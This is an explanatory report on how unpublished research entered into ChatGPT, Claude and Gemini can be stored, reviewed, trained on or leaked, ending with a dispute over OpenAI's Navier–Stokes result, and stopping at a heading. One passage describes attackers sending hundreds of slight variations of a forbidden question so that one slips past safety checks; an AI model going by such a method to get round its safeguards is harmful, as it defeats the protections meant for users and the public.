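# Confidentiality risks when academics put unpublished research into commercial chatbots

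## What researchers type into chatbots and how it can get out

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, which has learned from vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. The model runs in data centres controlled by a company, called the provider, rather than on the user's own computer. The provider is OpenAI for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude and Google for Gemini. Anything a user sends to the provider is a prompt, whether it is a typed question, pasted text, an uploaded file or a connected folder.

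Academics send chatbots a great deal of material. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages from just 1,819 scientists. Much of what researchers work on is confidential until they publish it, because scientists get credit for being first and patent offices accept only new inventions. Journals also promise authors that reviewers will keep manuscripts confidential, and study participants agree to let a particular team see their data. Researchers who put this material into a chatbot give a copy to a company that made none of those promises.

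### Four kinds of material

Researchers most often enter their own unpublished work, such as a draft, a dataset or a half-finished proof. The usual fear is that a rival will learn of a result early and publish it first. Jodie Salter, a writing specialist at the University of Guelph, also warns in *AI and Your Unpublished Writing* that a model could absorb unpublished text in training and reproduce it without attribution, so that the original author is later accused of plagiarism. That would take several unlikely steps. Being scooped harms every co-author, including those who never opened the chatbot, and it harms doctoral students most, because one result may be most of a thesis. Salter therefore tells supervisors not to upload students' drafts for feedback. Some universities formally classify such material. At Columbia University, *Data Privacy and Security for AI Platforms* (Ames, 2026)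 lists unreleased research data as confidential, along with student records and legal contracts.

Making an invention public before filing for a patent can destroy the right to one, which harms the inventor, the university that would usually own the patent and any company that hoped to license it. Salter suggests that even temporary storage by a chatbot provider may count as early disclosure. Whether a chat behind a login counts as public is a legal question, though, and the answer is less clear than Salter's warning implies.

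A reviewer who pastes a confidential manuscript or grant proposal into a chatbot to speed up a report gives away someone else's unpublished work. The harm falls on the authors, who did not agree to the upload and will probably never learn of it.

Uploading protected data about people (patient records, interview transcripts, genetic data) puts the study's participants at risk, and they have even less control than an author does. Scholars often receive such data under a data use agreement, a contract that names who may see the data and where it may go. The harm to the researcher can also come sooner, because an upload can breach that contract even if nobody ever reads the file. Salter describes a professor whose students were keen to see how AI would analyse their qualitative data and did not know that the lab had binding contracts that any such upload would have violated.

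### Three kinds of account

What the provider may do with a prompt depends first on the type of account. A consumer account is a personal subscription, free or paid, and paying does not by itself make prompts confidential. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans share data for training by default, and users must opt out by switching this off.

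A business account is a workspace that a company or university rents under a contract that, by default, excludes training on the workspace's content. ChatGPT Edu, the version for universities, works this way. Ames adds that at Columbia the university's own system administrators cannot see what individuals type. Google also publishes separate terms for business, education and public-sector customers. A researcher can have a personal account open in one browser tab and a university account in the next, using much the same model under quite different rules.

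The API lets programs, rather than people, send text to a model. A lab that wants to label ten thousand abstracts, for example, can write a script that sends each one to the provider and collects the answers. OpenAI does not train on this traffic by default, though an organisation can choose to share its inputs and outputs. Many third-party apps reach a model through an API, and their makers also handle the text, under their own terms.

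A chatbot plan's name does not always show whether the company trains on a user's data by default. In *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, a November 2026 announcement, OpenAI offers up to 200,000 researchers free access to ChatGPT Plus, a personal plan, but it does not train on data from this programme by default. Two colleagues who both use Plus could therefore have opposite defaults on training.

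### One draft, from upload to training

When a postdoctoral researcher with an ordinary consumer account uploads a draft paper containing a table of unpublished measurements and asks for a shorter abstract, the browser sends the file to the provider's servers. Software there feeds the text to the model, along with the request and anything earlier in the conversation. Producing the answer doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, so at this point the model has not learned the table.

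Ames calls it a common misunderstanding that each prompt stands alone, since many services now keep details of a user's interests and goals across sessions. This memory is tied to the user's account and does not change the model that everyone else uses. Content can also go to other companies. OpenAI shares it with selected service providers under confidentiality obligations. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, when a user connects an outside service to Gemini, that service processes the data under its own policy.

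The provider now has a stored log containing the file, the request and the answer. If the researcher deletes the chat, it disappears from the screen at once and from the provider's storage later, within 30 days according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. OpenAI keeps deleted chats for longer if it must for security or legal reasons, or if it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account.

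A person may also read the log. Google passes a subset of Gemini chats to human reviewers, some of them contractors, who judge whether the answers were poor or harmful and suggest better ones. It disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to contractors. This protects a draft paper less than most chats, because the first page usually gives the authors' names and department, and a specialist could often recognise the group from its methods alone. Google and OpenAI both tell users not to enter sensitive material that they would not want a reviewer to see.

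De-identification goes a step further and removes names and other direct identifiers from the text itself. It might remove the author's name from the title page, but it would leave the table of a new alloy's melting points intact because they identify nobody. The technique is meant to protect people, and an unpublished finding is no safer without its author's name. Removing the name may even make it harder for the author to prove where the finding came from.

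Finally, if the researcher never opted out, the draft may enter training. Anthropic's public notice on the subject describes two broad steps. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the open web and from datasets the company buys or obtains by agreement. Post-training then turns the model into a useful assistant. People rate several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and reinforcement learning makes the better-rated kinds of answer more likely. Developers also fine-tune the model by training it further on selected examples of good answers.

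Anthropic may train on a user's chats if the user has allowed it, if the user has submitted feedback, or if the company's systems have flagged the chat as a breach of its usage policy. It may use the same material at more than one stage of training, and again for later models, so one cannot assume that chats affect only the final refinement. The stage matters to the postdoc. If the model is trained to predict the text of the draft, it is trained directly to reproduce the numbers in the table. If the provider uses only a rating of the answer, the model learns something about what makes a good abstract but little about alloys.

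Even after a user opts out, clicking thumbs up or thumbs down can make the entire conversation available for training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. This exception is easy to miss. Our postdoc might have turned training off months ago, then clicked thumbs up on the new abstract and so made the whole draft available for training, including the table. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (a model that reads and changes the files in a project and runs commands on it), has a separate control for training on full environments, and changing the ChatGPT setting does not affect it.

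A model whose training ended last month cannot have learned from a chat this week, so its training cannot explain how that chat got out. Opting out today does not remove anything a model has already learned from earlier chats.

People who argue about these risks often confuse three claims: that the provider stores a text, that the provider trains on it, and that someone else can see it. Each can be true without the others. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats, which do not appear in the user's history, but it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Strangers can open a chat that a user has published through a share link, even if the provider never trains on it. A draft could be in a training set without any person reading it or any model repeating it. Showing that a company stored a paper does not establish that anyone else benefited from it.

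### Four ways out

Researchers worry most that a chatbot will be trained on their work and then reveal it in answers to other users, but this route also takes the most steps. The account must permit training, the provider must select that chat, the model must retain something specific from it, and another user must then ask a question that brings it out. Only the provider can check its records for the middle steps, so outsiders can at best test the model's answers. Anthropic says that its models do not store text like a database, but it also explains in the same notice that removing repeated passages before pretraining can reduce the likelihood of a model reproducing its training text, which implies that reproduction can happen. A model might also pass on an idea without any of its wording, which would be much harder to detect.

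Staff, contractors or courts can gain access to what a researcher types into a chatbot even if the model never learns from it. OpenAI says authorised people may look at user content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support, to handle legal matters, and to improve models. Opting out prevents only the last. Once reviewers have seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. Anthropic reserves the right to disclose personal data in its training material to authorities or other third parties where it believes in good faith that the law requires it. Researchers whose work is of interest to a litigant, such as a patent challenger, therefore have some reason to care about what a provider still has on file.

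Chats become exposed to other users or outsiders through a fault or a setting. Obsidian Security, a security company, describes in its *Incident Watch* how a researcher collected 143,000 publicly accessible conversations from several chatbots, some containing access keys that looked valid. The users had created sharing links, which anyone who found them could open. A chatbot's website design can also expose chats. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) examined the web pages of 42 chatbot platforms, including specialised services for health, law and education. They found that 21 sent conversation titles to third-party trackers, the analytics and advertising scripts common across the web, and that nine sent users' prompts word for word. A title alone can be revealing, since many chatbots write it automatically from what the user has asked.

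*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers at the industrial security firm Dragos planted canary tokens in some two million prompts. A canary token is a fake secret, such as a link or a password, that alerts its owner when anyone uses it. The researchers found three breaches at providers, theft of prompts, and cases in which a provider had ignored a setting for zero data retention, under which it should not store prompts after answering them. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) recounts that outsiders used some of the planted cloud credentials. Dragos sells security products and so has an interest in alarm, but the use of the credentials is strong evidence of leaks. An automated safety scanner might conceivably open a planted link, but a stranger who logs in with a planted password must have obtained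 the prompt somehow. Some of the unauthorised access took place at inference marketplaces, which pass a customer's prompts to other companies for an answer. A lab that uses one to save money sends its prompts through at least one more company.

The remaining route is analysis of many chats together, which can reveal research plans even if no single draft leaks. If several groups begin asking about the same class of superconductor in the same month, a provider that sorts its logs by topic can see the field's interests shifting before any of the groups has published. Providers already sort chats by broad topic. OpenAI (2026) estimated from a random sample of anonymised chats that weekly messages on advanced science and mathematics had reached nearly 8.4 million by the end of 2025, up from 5.7 million. Liao and colleagues sorted scientists' messages by research task, and 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*,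 notes that they used a software tool and did not read each message. Sorting this way keeps individual messages from human readers but does not hide patterns across many chats.

These counts contain no public evidence that a provider has used such patterns to choose its own research topics, though outsiders could not easily tell if one had. The usual privacy settings do not cover this kind of analysis. Google states that a user's Gemini settings do not control its processing of chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. The scientists Liao and colleagues studied all belonged to the programme for academic researchers, whose data OpenAI does not train on by default. OpenAI could keep that promise and still analyse what they had sent.

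## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep and train on

Storage and training rules differ between consumer, business and API accounts. Personal ChatGPT users can opt out of training with a switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone", according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. They can also opt out through the company's privacy portal. Their chats stay in the account until they delete them, as OpenAI explains in *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. OpenAI stated in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that a university's administrators decide how long its ChatGPT Edu workspace keeps chats.

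Anthropic gives its terms for personal users in *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) and covers institutions and the API in *How long do you store my organization’s data?* *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) names Google's Gemini among the chatbots whose makers collect conversations to improve them, and explains how to opt out.

| Account | Training | Storage | Human review and exceptions | Terms as of |
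|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro | On by default. Users opt out with the switch or through the privacy portal. | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days. | Staff and contractors may read chats to improve models, unless the user has opted out, and for abuse, support or legal matters. A thumbs up or down makes the whole chat available for training. Legal or security duties can extend storage. | OpenAI, November 2026; OpenAI, December 2026 |
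| ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu | Off by default. The organisation can choose to share data. | Administrators set the period. Deleted chats go within 30 days. | Legal duties can extend storage. | Training: OpenAI, December 2026. Storage: OpenAI, June 2025 |
| OpenAI API | Off by default. The organisation can choose to share data. | 30 days in OpenAI's logs, or nothing under zero data retention. | Legal duties can extend storage. | Training: OpenAI, December 2026. Storage: OpenAI, June 2025 |
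| Claude Free, Pro, Max | Depends on a privacy setting, which users can change at any time. | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days. De-identified training copies: up to five years. | Reviewers may read chats if the user allows training. Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to two years and chats with feedback for five. | Anthropic, March 2026; Anthropic, July 2026 |
| Claude for Work, Enterprise | Off by default. | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days. | Flagged chats: up to two years. Feedback: five years. | Anthropic, June 2026 |
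| Anthropic API | Off by default. | 30 days, or nothing under zero data retention. | Flagged text: up to two years. The strongest models have had a separate 30-day rule since 9 June 2026. | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Gemini, personal | On by default, with an opt-out. | 18 months by default in 2025. | Reviewers, some of them contractors, read a subset of chats. Google keeps those for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. | James, September 2026, and Google's privacy notice |

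ChatGPT's training switch does not cover every use of OpenAI's products. A signed-in user's choice applies on both web and phone, but someone who uses ChatGPT without signing in has to choose separately in each browser. Voice mode and Codex each have their own control. OpenAI may also train on personal-account sessions in Daybreak, its programme for more sensitive work such as cybersecurity, even when the switch is off. It says it does this to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse.

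Deleting a chat can leave uploaded files behind. If the postdoc with the alloy paper deletes the chat in which the draft was uploaded, a copy may remain in ChatGPT's Library, a separate area where it can save uploaded files. Files in a shared project stay until someone deletes the file or the project, or until a workspace policy removes them. Archiving a chat doesn't affect how long OpenAI keeps it or whether OpenAI may train on it.

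Anthropic leaves the raw content of connected services, such as Google Drive, out of its training data, but it can train on anything the user copies into the chat. Claude's answers are also part of the conversation, so if Claude quotes three paragraphs from a connected file, Anthropic can presumably train on those paragraphs.

When Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as a breach of its usage policy, the company can keep the text for up to two years and the classification score for up to seven. It may also use flagged chats to train the models its safety team uses, even if the user has opted out of training. Researchers who study toxins or malware are more likely than medieval historians to have a chat flagged by accident, so Anthropic could keep the work their labs most want to protect for longer than other chats.

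Zero data retention used to avoid most of these complications, because a provider can't lose, read or hand over data it never stored. Since 9 June 2026, however, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers for 30 days when an organisation uses a Mythos-class model, its most capable kind, which includes Claude Fable 5. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, this applies even to customers with a zero-retention agreement. Anthropic's reason is that some attacks can be detected only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question in the hope that one gets through, and software that checks each request separately and keeps no record will miss the pattern.

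A lab with a zero-retention contract therefore had to choose between the contract's protection and the best model, although it could allow storage in one workspace and keep the old terms in the others. By default no Anthropic employee can read the stored text, and a small group of approved reviewers can open it only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. Labs may soon no longer have to make this choice. Anthropic's *Zero data retention with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is now in beta* (2026) announced on 23 November that a new detection system, in public beta, works without giving up zero retention.

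### How the rules changed

Anthropic announced its current terms for personal accounts on 28 August 2025. Before then, it trained on a personal user's chats only if the user had opted in, according to Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025), written for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to online services' terms. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic said it would ask every personal user to decide whether to allow training. New users would choose when they signed up. Existing users would see a pop-up window and would have to choose by a deadline to keep using Claude. Anthropic first set the deadline at 28 September, the date given in the law firm Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), and later moved it to 8 October.

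Anthropic described the change as giving users a choice, while Wheeler called it a move from opt-in to opt-out, and Goldfarb likewise told clients that training was now the default. I think these accounts disagree less than they seem to. Users did have to answer, but on Goldfarb's reading the answer was yes unless they changed it, and many people click through a pop-up to get to their work.

The change in storage was larger. Anthropic would now keep chats for up to five years, in de-identified form, if the user allowed training, while everyone else stayed on the existing 30-day terms. Both changes applied only to new or resumed chats. Anthropic's training data includes the entire related conversation, so a researcher who kept one long conversation per project, had allowed training and returned to an old thread with one more question would apparently have made the whole thread eligible for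 training. The changes did not apply to Claude for Work, Claude for Education or the API.

OpenAI's latest revision matters less for unpublished work. ConductAtlas archives companies' terms and uses a language model to summarise the differences, and no person reads the summaries. According to its summary, OpenAI's US privacy policy took a new effective date of 10 September 2026, and the company removed references to its Sora and Atlas products and disclosed more about the advertising data it collects from Free and Go users. The summary lists no change to the training rule.

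Researchers on a free plan might still worry about advertising, since OpenAI shares limited data with marketing partners. The company says it does not share ChatGPT conversations with advertisers. Its policy covers sharing a user's history with ads and the interests OpenAI associates with that user, which could hint at a research topic but would not contain a draft.

### Deleted chats and the New York Times case

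For several months in 2025, OpenAI could not keep its promise to erase deleted chats. The New York Times had sued the company for copyright infringement and wanted chat logs as evidence. In mid-May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve logs it would otherwise have deleted. Many users learned of the order only in June. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* quotes a post, viewed more than a million times, by a user appalled that a judge might look through deleted chats.

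The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as the API for customers without a zero-retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, and the court confirmed the Enterprise exclusion at a hearing on 27 May. A doctoral student on a university's Edu workspace could therefore still have a chat erased within 30 days, while a professor with a personal Pro plan could not. The order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI held no copies of their data to preserve.

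OpenAI called the demand an overreach and appealed. Its duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. On 22 October, OpenAI said it was still storing some user data from April to September 2025 because the newspaper continued to demand it. It said it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The stored period probably begins in April because chats deleted that month were still awaiting erasure when the judge acted. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the data, and only to meet legal obligations.

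The plaintiffs also wanted to read chat logs. In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (12 November 2025), OpenAI objected to handing over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Judge Wang had ordered it to produce them in de-identified form, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The sample came from personal accounts between December 2022 and November 2024, before the preservation order, so it would have consisted largely of chats that users had never deleted.

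ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by late 2025, so any particular draft is unlikely to be among the 20 million logs. If one is, de-identification would do little to disguise it. The lawyers and experts who read the logs are bound by a court's confidentiality rules and have no obvious interest in the research. The risk would be greater in a lawsuit where the opposing party was the researcher's competitor.

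### The professor who lost two years of work

In January 2026 *Nature* published a career column by Marcel Bucher, a plant scientist at the University of Cologne, about losing work he had stored in ChatGPT. Bucher had turned off a data-consent option to find out whether the service would still work fully without his data. His chats disappeared, along with two years of grant applications, lecture notes, publication drafts and exam analyses. He says he saw no warning and could not undo it.

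In *When the bot ate your homework*, a reply to the column, Krammer (2026) argues that sympathy for the professor should not hide the foreseeable risk of relying on a commercial platform to keep one's work safe. That's a fair point, since a copy on a university drive would have made the loss only an annoyance, but it doesn't explain why a privacy setting should delete anything.

Bucher's account does not match OpenAI's instructions as of November 2026, which state that turning off the training switch neither deletes nor hides saved chats. Bucher may have used a different control, the product may have changed since, or the software may have failed. Only OpenAI's logs could show which. According to both the instructions and Bucher's column, neither users nor OpenAI's support staff can recover a deleted chat.

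Bucher dates the loss to August 2025, when the preservation order was still in force. If the order covered his account, OpenAI may have been holding copies of the chats he could not get back, which it could access only for legal purposes.

### Contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

The best-documented of the September 2026 reports, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), draws on leaked internal documents and real prompts seen by the news site 404 Media. It reports that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT users' prompts, sometimes as whole conversations, and to rate and criticise the answers. The documents show that the contractors were training the chatbot to flatter users less and to stop describing itself as if it were human.

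OpenAI did not dispute that contractors read ChatGPT conversations. It says it tries to remove personal information before prompts reach reviewers, but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Reviewers do not see usernames, but according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), they can see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. For a scientist, that could be worse than showing a username, because a summary that mentions a city and a rare class of compounds may point to one laboratory.

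A model called Privacy Filter strips out personal information. OpenAI warns on the model's page that it can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context.

When 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, the company did not answer before publication and afterwards pointed to a help page. As of December 2026, OpenAI's help pages listed model improvement among the reasons for human access and said the company may send selected portions of chats to service providers for annotation. The practice is therefore disclosed to anyone who looks for it, but the leak revealed its scale and the detail of what reviewers see. One person who works with the prompts told 404 Media that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

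European law may require more than a help page. Constantin cites *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a company collecting people's data must tell them at that point about its recipients, whether or not the recipients could identify them. On Constantin's reading, this duty would apply even when a contractor can't work out who wrote a prompt. The ruling was not about OpenAI, and a regulator would still have to decide whether the company's notices are good enough.

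Anthropic confirmed that it, too, uses human review for users who have allowed training, and said that it removes account identifiers first. At both companies, the training setting therefore also determines whether reviewers may read a chat for model improvement. If the setting changes without the user's action, reviewers may be able to read chats that the user meant to keep out of training.

### Reports of switches turning back on

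On 9 and 10 September 2026, users of the forum Hacker News reported that ChatGPT's training setting had come back on after they turned it off. *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a post on The AI Downside, a blog critical of the industry, collects their accounts. The person who started the thread had turned training off, noted the date, and later found it on again. Another had turned it off the week before and found it back on that morning. A third noticed the change after resubscribing and updating the app. Several others, many of them in the EU, said that their setting had stayed off for months or years.

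Unlike the account of Project Lily, these user reports are not backed by documents. People misremember settings, and users whose setting never changed have less reason to post. Some may have been looking at a different setting, since each account has its own and using ChatGPT without signing in creates a separate one for that browser. The blog suggests that some app updates or changes of plan may reset the choice, and finds no evidence that OpenAI was resetting it on purpose. The number of similar complaints makes a software fault plausible, though nobody outside the company can say how common it is.

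The developer Edoardo Contente argued that the existence of two opt-outs made it look as though OpenAI might train on the chats of someone who had used only one. Thomas Sottiaux, replying for OpenAI, called this "flatly false" and said that either opt-out is enough, which matches OpenAI's documentation. An OpenAI employee responded in the thread to the separate reports of switches coming back on, writing that the company takes great care to respect people's privacy, but did not explain the reports.

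If a setting did revert, the harm would depend on how long the user took to notice. A researcher who switched training off in March and found it on in September cannot tell from the screen when it changed, and any chat in between may have been eligible for use in training. A request through the privacy portal is therefore a sensible second step. OpenAI says it isn't needed, but it takes only a few minutes and does not depend on the switch in the app.

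### Why opting out does not undo earlier training

A provider that trains on a chat first copies it from the user's account into a dataset, usually after removing names. Training software then processes the dataset in small batches, adjusting the model's parameters after each one so that the model would predict that batch slightly better. Each adjustment changes a great many parameters, and later batches change the same ones again, so a researcher's table isn't stored in any one part of the model that could be removed. The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the text, which is very expensive for a large model.

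Opting out can still keep a chat out of the next model's training data. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) that it trained each new generation of its models from scratch on a new dataset, which gives it a chance to leave data out each time. The two companies' terms differ on whether they promise to leave out opted-out chats.

OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations once a user opts out, but this promise does not cover earlier ones. Anthropic promises to exclude both earlier and new chats from future training when a user turns off the training setting, and to exclude any chat the user deletes. Neither of Anthropic's promises covers training runs already in progress or models already trained. To keep these promises, Anthropic must be able to find a particular user's chats among training copies from which it has removed identifying details, but it does not explain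 how.

OpenAI exempts de-identified chats from deletion, which can leave users with no way to remove them. Under the privacy policy, as ConductAtlas quotes it, this exemption applies to users who have given OpenAI permission, presumably to train on their chats. Once the link to the account is gone, the company could hardly find the postdoc's chat if asked to. Deleting a chat before it is de-identified would help, but OpenAI does not tell users when that happens.

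Old text could also persist indirectly. OpenAI says it develops its systems partly with synthetic data, meaning text that a model has generated. If an older model learned something from a user's chat and then wrote training examples for a newer one, the newer model could pick up a trace of it, even if it was trained from scratch without the chat. Nobody has shown this happening with an unpublished paper, and a single finding would be unlikely to survive both steps.

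### What an outsider can check

The wording of providers' promises is the easiest thing to check, if someone has saved it. OpenAI's help pages change without a visible history, and ConductAtlas' *Data Deletion Timeline* counted 24 changes to OpenAI's documents in one 30-day period. Anthropic publishes its own record, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, which summarises what changed on 8 July 2026, including new detail on longer tasks and connected apps. Researchers who may need to prove what a provider promised should save a copy of the terms on the day they upload their work.

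Users can also take a dated photo of their training setting and check the setting again after each update. They can request a copy of their ChatGPT data, although on Edu an administrator must allow this. The copy would show the data OpenAI associates with the account, but not data the company has separated from it.

Storage is harder to verify, because outsiders cannot see whether a company deletes a file from its servers on the thirtieth day. Planted secrets, such as those in the Dragos experiment, can expose a provider that has kept something it promised not to keep. A secret that never resurfaces proves little, because the provider could store the text without leaking it. Anthropic offers some institutions a partial view. It records every instance of human access to stored conversations with its strongest models in a log that reviewers cannot alter, and eligible organisations can add their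 own audit logs and hold the encryption keys. OpenAI says that it also monitors and logs staff access to user content, but it does not let personal users see those logs.

A provider's promise not to train on a given chat is the hardest to check. California requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists information that users provide among the company's sources and gives the size of its datasets as trillions of tokens. It does not give the number of chats used, the months they came from, or the models trained on them, so nobody could use it to find out whether an opt-out had worked.

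Courts can order providers to hand over records, as one did with 20 million ChatGPT logs, but getting that order took a major newspaper years of litigation. A scientist who suspects that a draft was used in training would need similar records to check. Without them, the scientist can only decide whether to believe the provider. Anyone weighing OpenAI's statements about the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster is in the same position.

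## The Navier–Stokes dispute between Tristan Buckmaster and OpenAI

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic spent about a year studying whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. They put all their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. Late on 7 September 2026 they published their results and a statement by Buckmaster. The next morning OpenAI announced, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that one of its unreleased models had solved a more famous problem in the same field. Buckmaster writes that he had already asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on the drafts, but got no answer.

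He says he does not know whether it did. Only OpenAI could find out for certain, but the dates and proofs make some explanations much more likely than others.

### Forced and unforced blowup

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, which they treat as continuous, ignoring its molecules:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p = ν∆u + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the internal friction that makes honey flow slowly) and f is any outside force, such as gravity. The second equation means that the fluid keeps its volume. In a blowup, also called a singularity, the speed of a flow that started out smooth grows without limit in a finite time. Viscosity evens out differences in speed, and most specialists used to expect it to prevent a blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question of whether a blowup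 can happen one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, with $1 million for an answer.

Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, allowed four kinds of answer. Versions A and B are proofs that the flow always stays smooth, either in infinite space or in a box that repeats forever. Versions C and D are proofs that the flow can break down, and they permit a smooth outside force. A breakdown with such a force is called a "forced" blowup.

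The problem remains difficult even when a force f is allowed. In its proof, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, OpenAI points out that one can write down any flow and define f as whatever balances the equation. But f usually becomes infinite along with the velocity. It stays smooth only if the enormous terms in the equation cancel almost perfectly. Setting the viscosity to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a frictionless fluid and raise the same question.

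Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa started the approach of proving blowup with a force. By 2023 they had proved a blowup for the Euler equations with a rough force, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Their co-author Laín-Sanclemente describes the method in *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades* (2026). The force creates a series of layers of swirling fluid, each smaller and faster than the last, and each layer makes the next one grow. Infinitely many layers fit into a finite time. The force also absorbs the errors from simplifying the equations for each layer. Buckmaster and Alpöge set out to make that force smooth.

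### From 15 August to 8 September

For most of the year the two made slow progress. They first obtained a smooth force for a simpler equation that describes fluid seeping through a porous material. In *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), they and their coauthor Coiculescu explain that they used Claude to identify the key elements of the older proof and reproduce it. Claude and Codex then wrote most of the text and kept track of the constants, while the authors supplied ideas for adapting the argument.

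On 15 August 2026 Buckmaster and Alpöge obtained a forced blowup for the Euler equations. On 22 August they verified the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Buckmaster called the first version the most horrendous proof he had ever read, and the pair planned to spend weeks making it readable.

OpenAI began training its new model on 28 August. On Tuesday 1 September its staff heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and they set the model to work on all the open ones and a few others. The rumours were wrong about Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had solved the forced Euler problem. The two mathematicians also believed they had proved blowup for a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, but the check in Lean was not finished.

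On 3 September Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI. A colleague had told him of a rumour, heard from an analyst in Britain, that Anthropic had solved a major open problem. Buckmaster explained that he and Alpöge were working together privately, not for their employers, and had results they would soon post. He did not name the equations. The mathematician replied the same day, offering computing power and asking for details so that the two groups could avoid competing.

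Meanwhile, nearly 100 OpenAI agents took about 50 hours to prove a blowup for the Euler equations without any force. This surprised the staff, who moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. The staff also used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group of agents and pass them to the others. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compares the staff to a bumblebee carrying pollen between groups.

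On Saturday 5 September, 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents, a group of about 10,000 agents found a forced blowup for Navier–Stokes. GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had already released, took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. These times are consistent with a Tuesday launch, which would put the discovery no later than Saturday afternoon and the verification no later than Sunday morning. Buckmaster says that at 12:45 on Sunday OpenAI asked whether he could talk that day.

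Buckmaster spoke twice that afternoon with the mathematician he had written to and with Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research. Buckmaster says they first told him that the model had simply received the problem statement. During the calls he learned that a whole team had been involved, and that it had started with the unforced problem and tried easier problems such as the Euler equations. The team had sent its first prompt a few days earlier, after news of his work reached the company. OpenAI's published history matches most of this account. They also argued on the calls over whether Alpöge, who worked for a rival, could be an author of a joint paper. Buckmaster and Alpöge published late on Monday, earlier than they had wanted, and OpenAI followed on Tuesday 8 September.

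### What each side says about the drafts

Buckmaster's statement says that he and Alpöge had been putting all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. He asked whether the model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them, and OpenAI's representatives told him that it did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer. He writes that he does not know whether OpenAI used the data and that he is not accusing anyone.

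OpenAI replied on 8 September that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release, and that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". It said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. Bubeck told reporters the same day that OpenAI had not prompted its models with the pair's prompts or proofs, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

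These denials cover people reading the drafts and agents receiving them. Neither covers training on the drafts, which was Buckmaster's second question. Scientific American reported in another article that he had thought his Codex prompts were private.

Whether OpenAI could have trained on the prompts depends partly on the type of account, and Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* says it is unclear which type Buckmaster had. In an email of 3 September, he wrote that he paid for his group's tools from his own research funds, including a large bill to OpenAI, and that the project had no formal agreement behind it. This makes it unlikely that he used a ChatGPT Edu workspace rented by the university. The large bill could have come from heavy API use, a small business workspace or several expensive personal plans, and only the personal plans would have allowed training by default. Neither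 Buckmaster nor Alpöge has said whether he had opted out, and Alpöge may have used his own account.

### Why the later denial covers only two months

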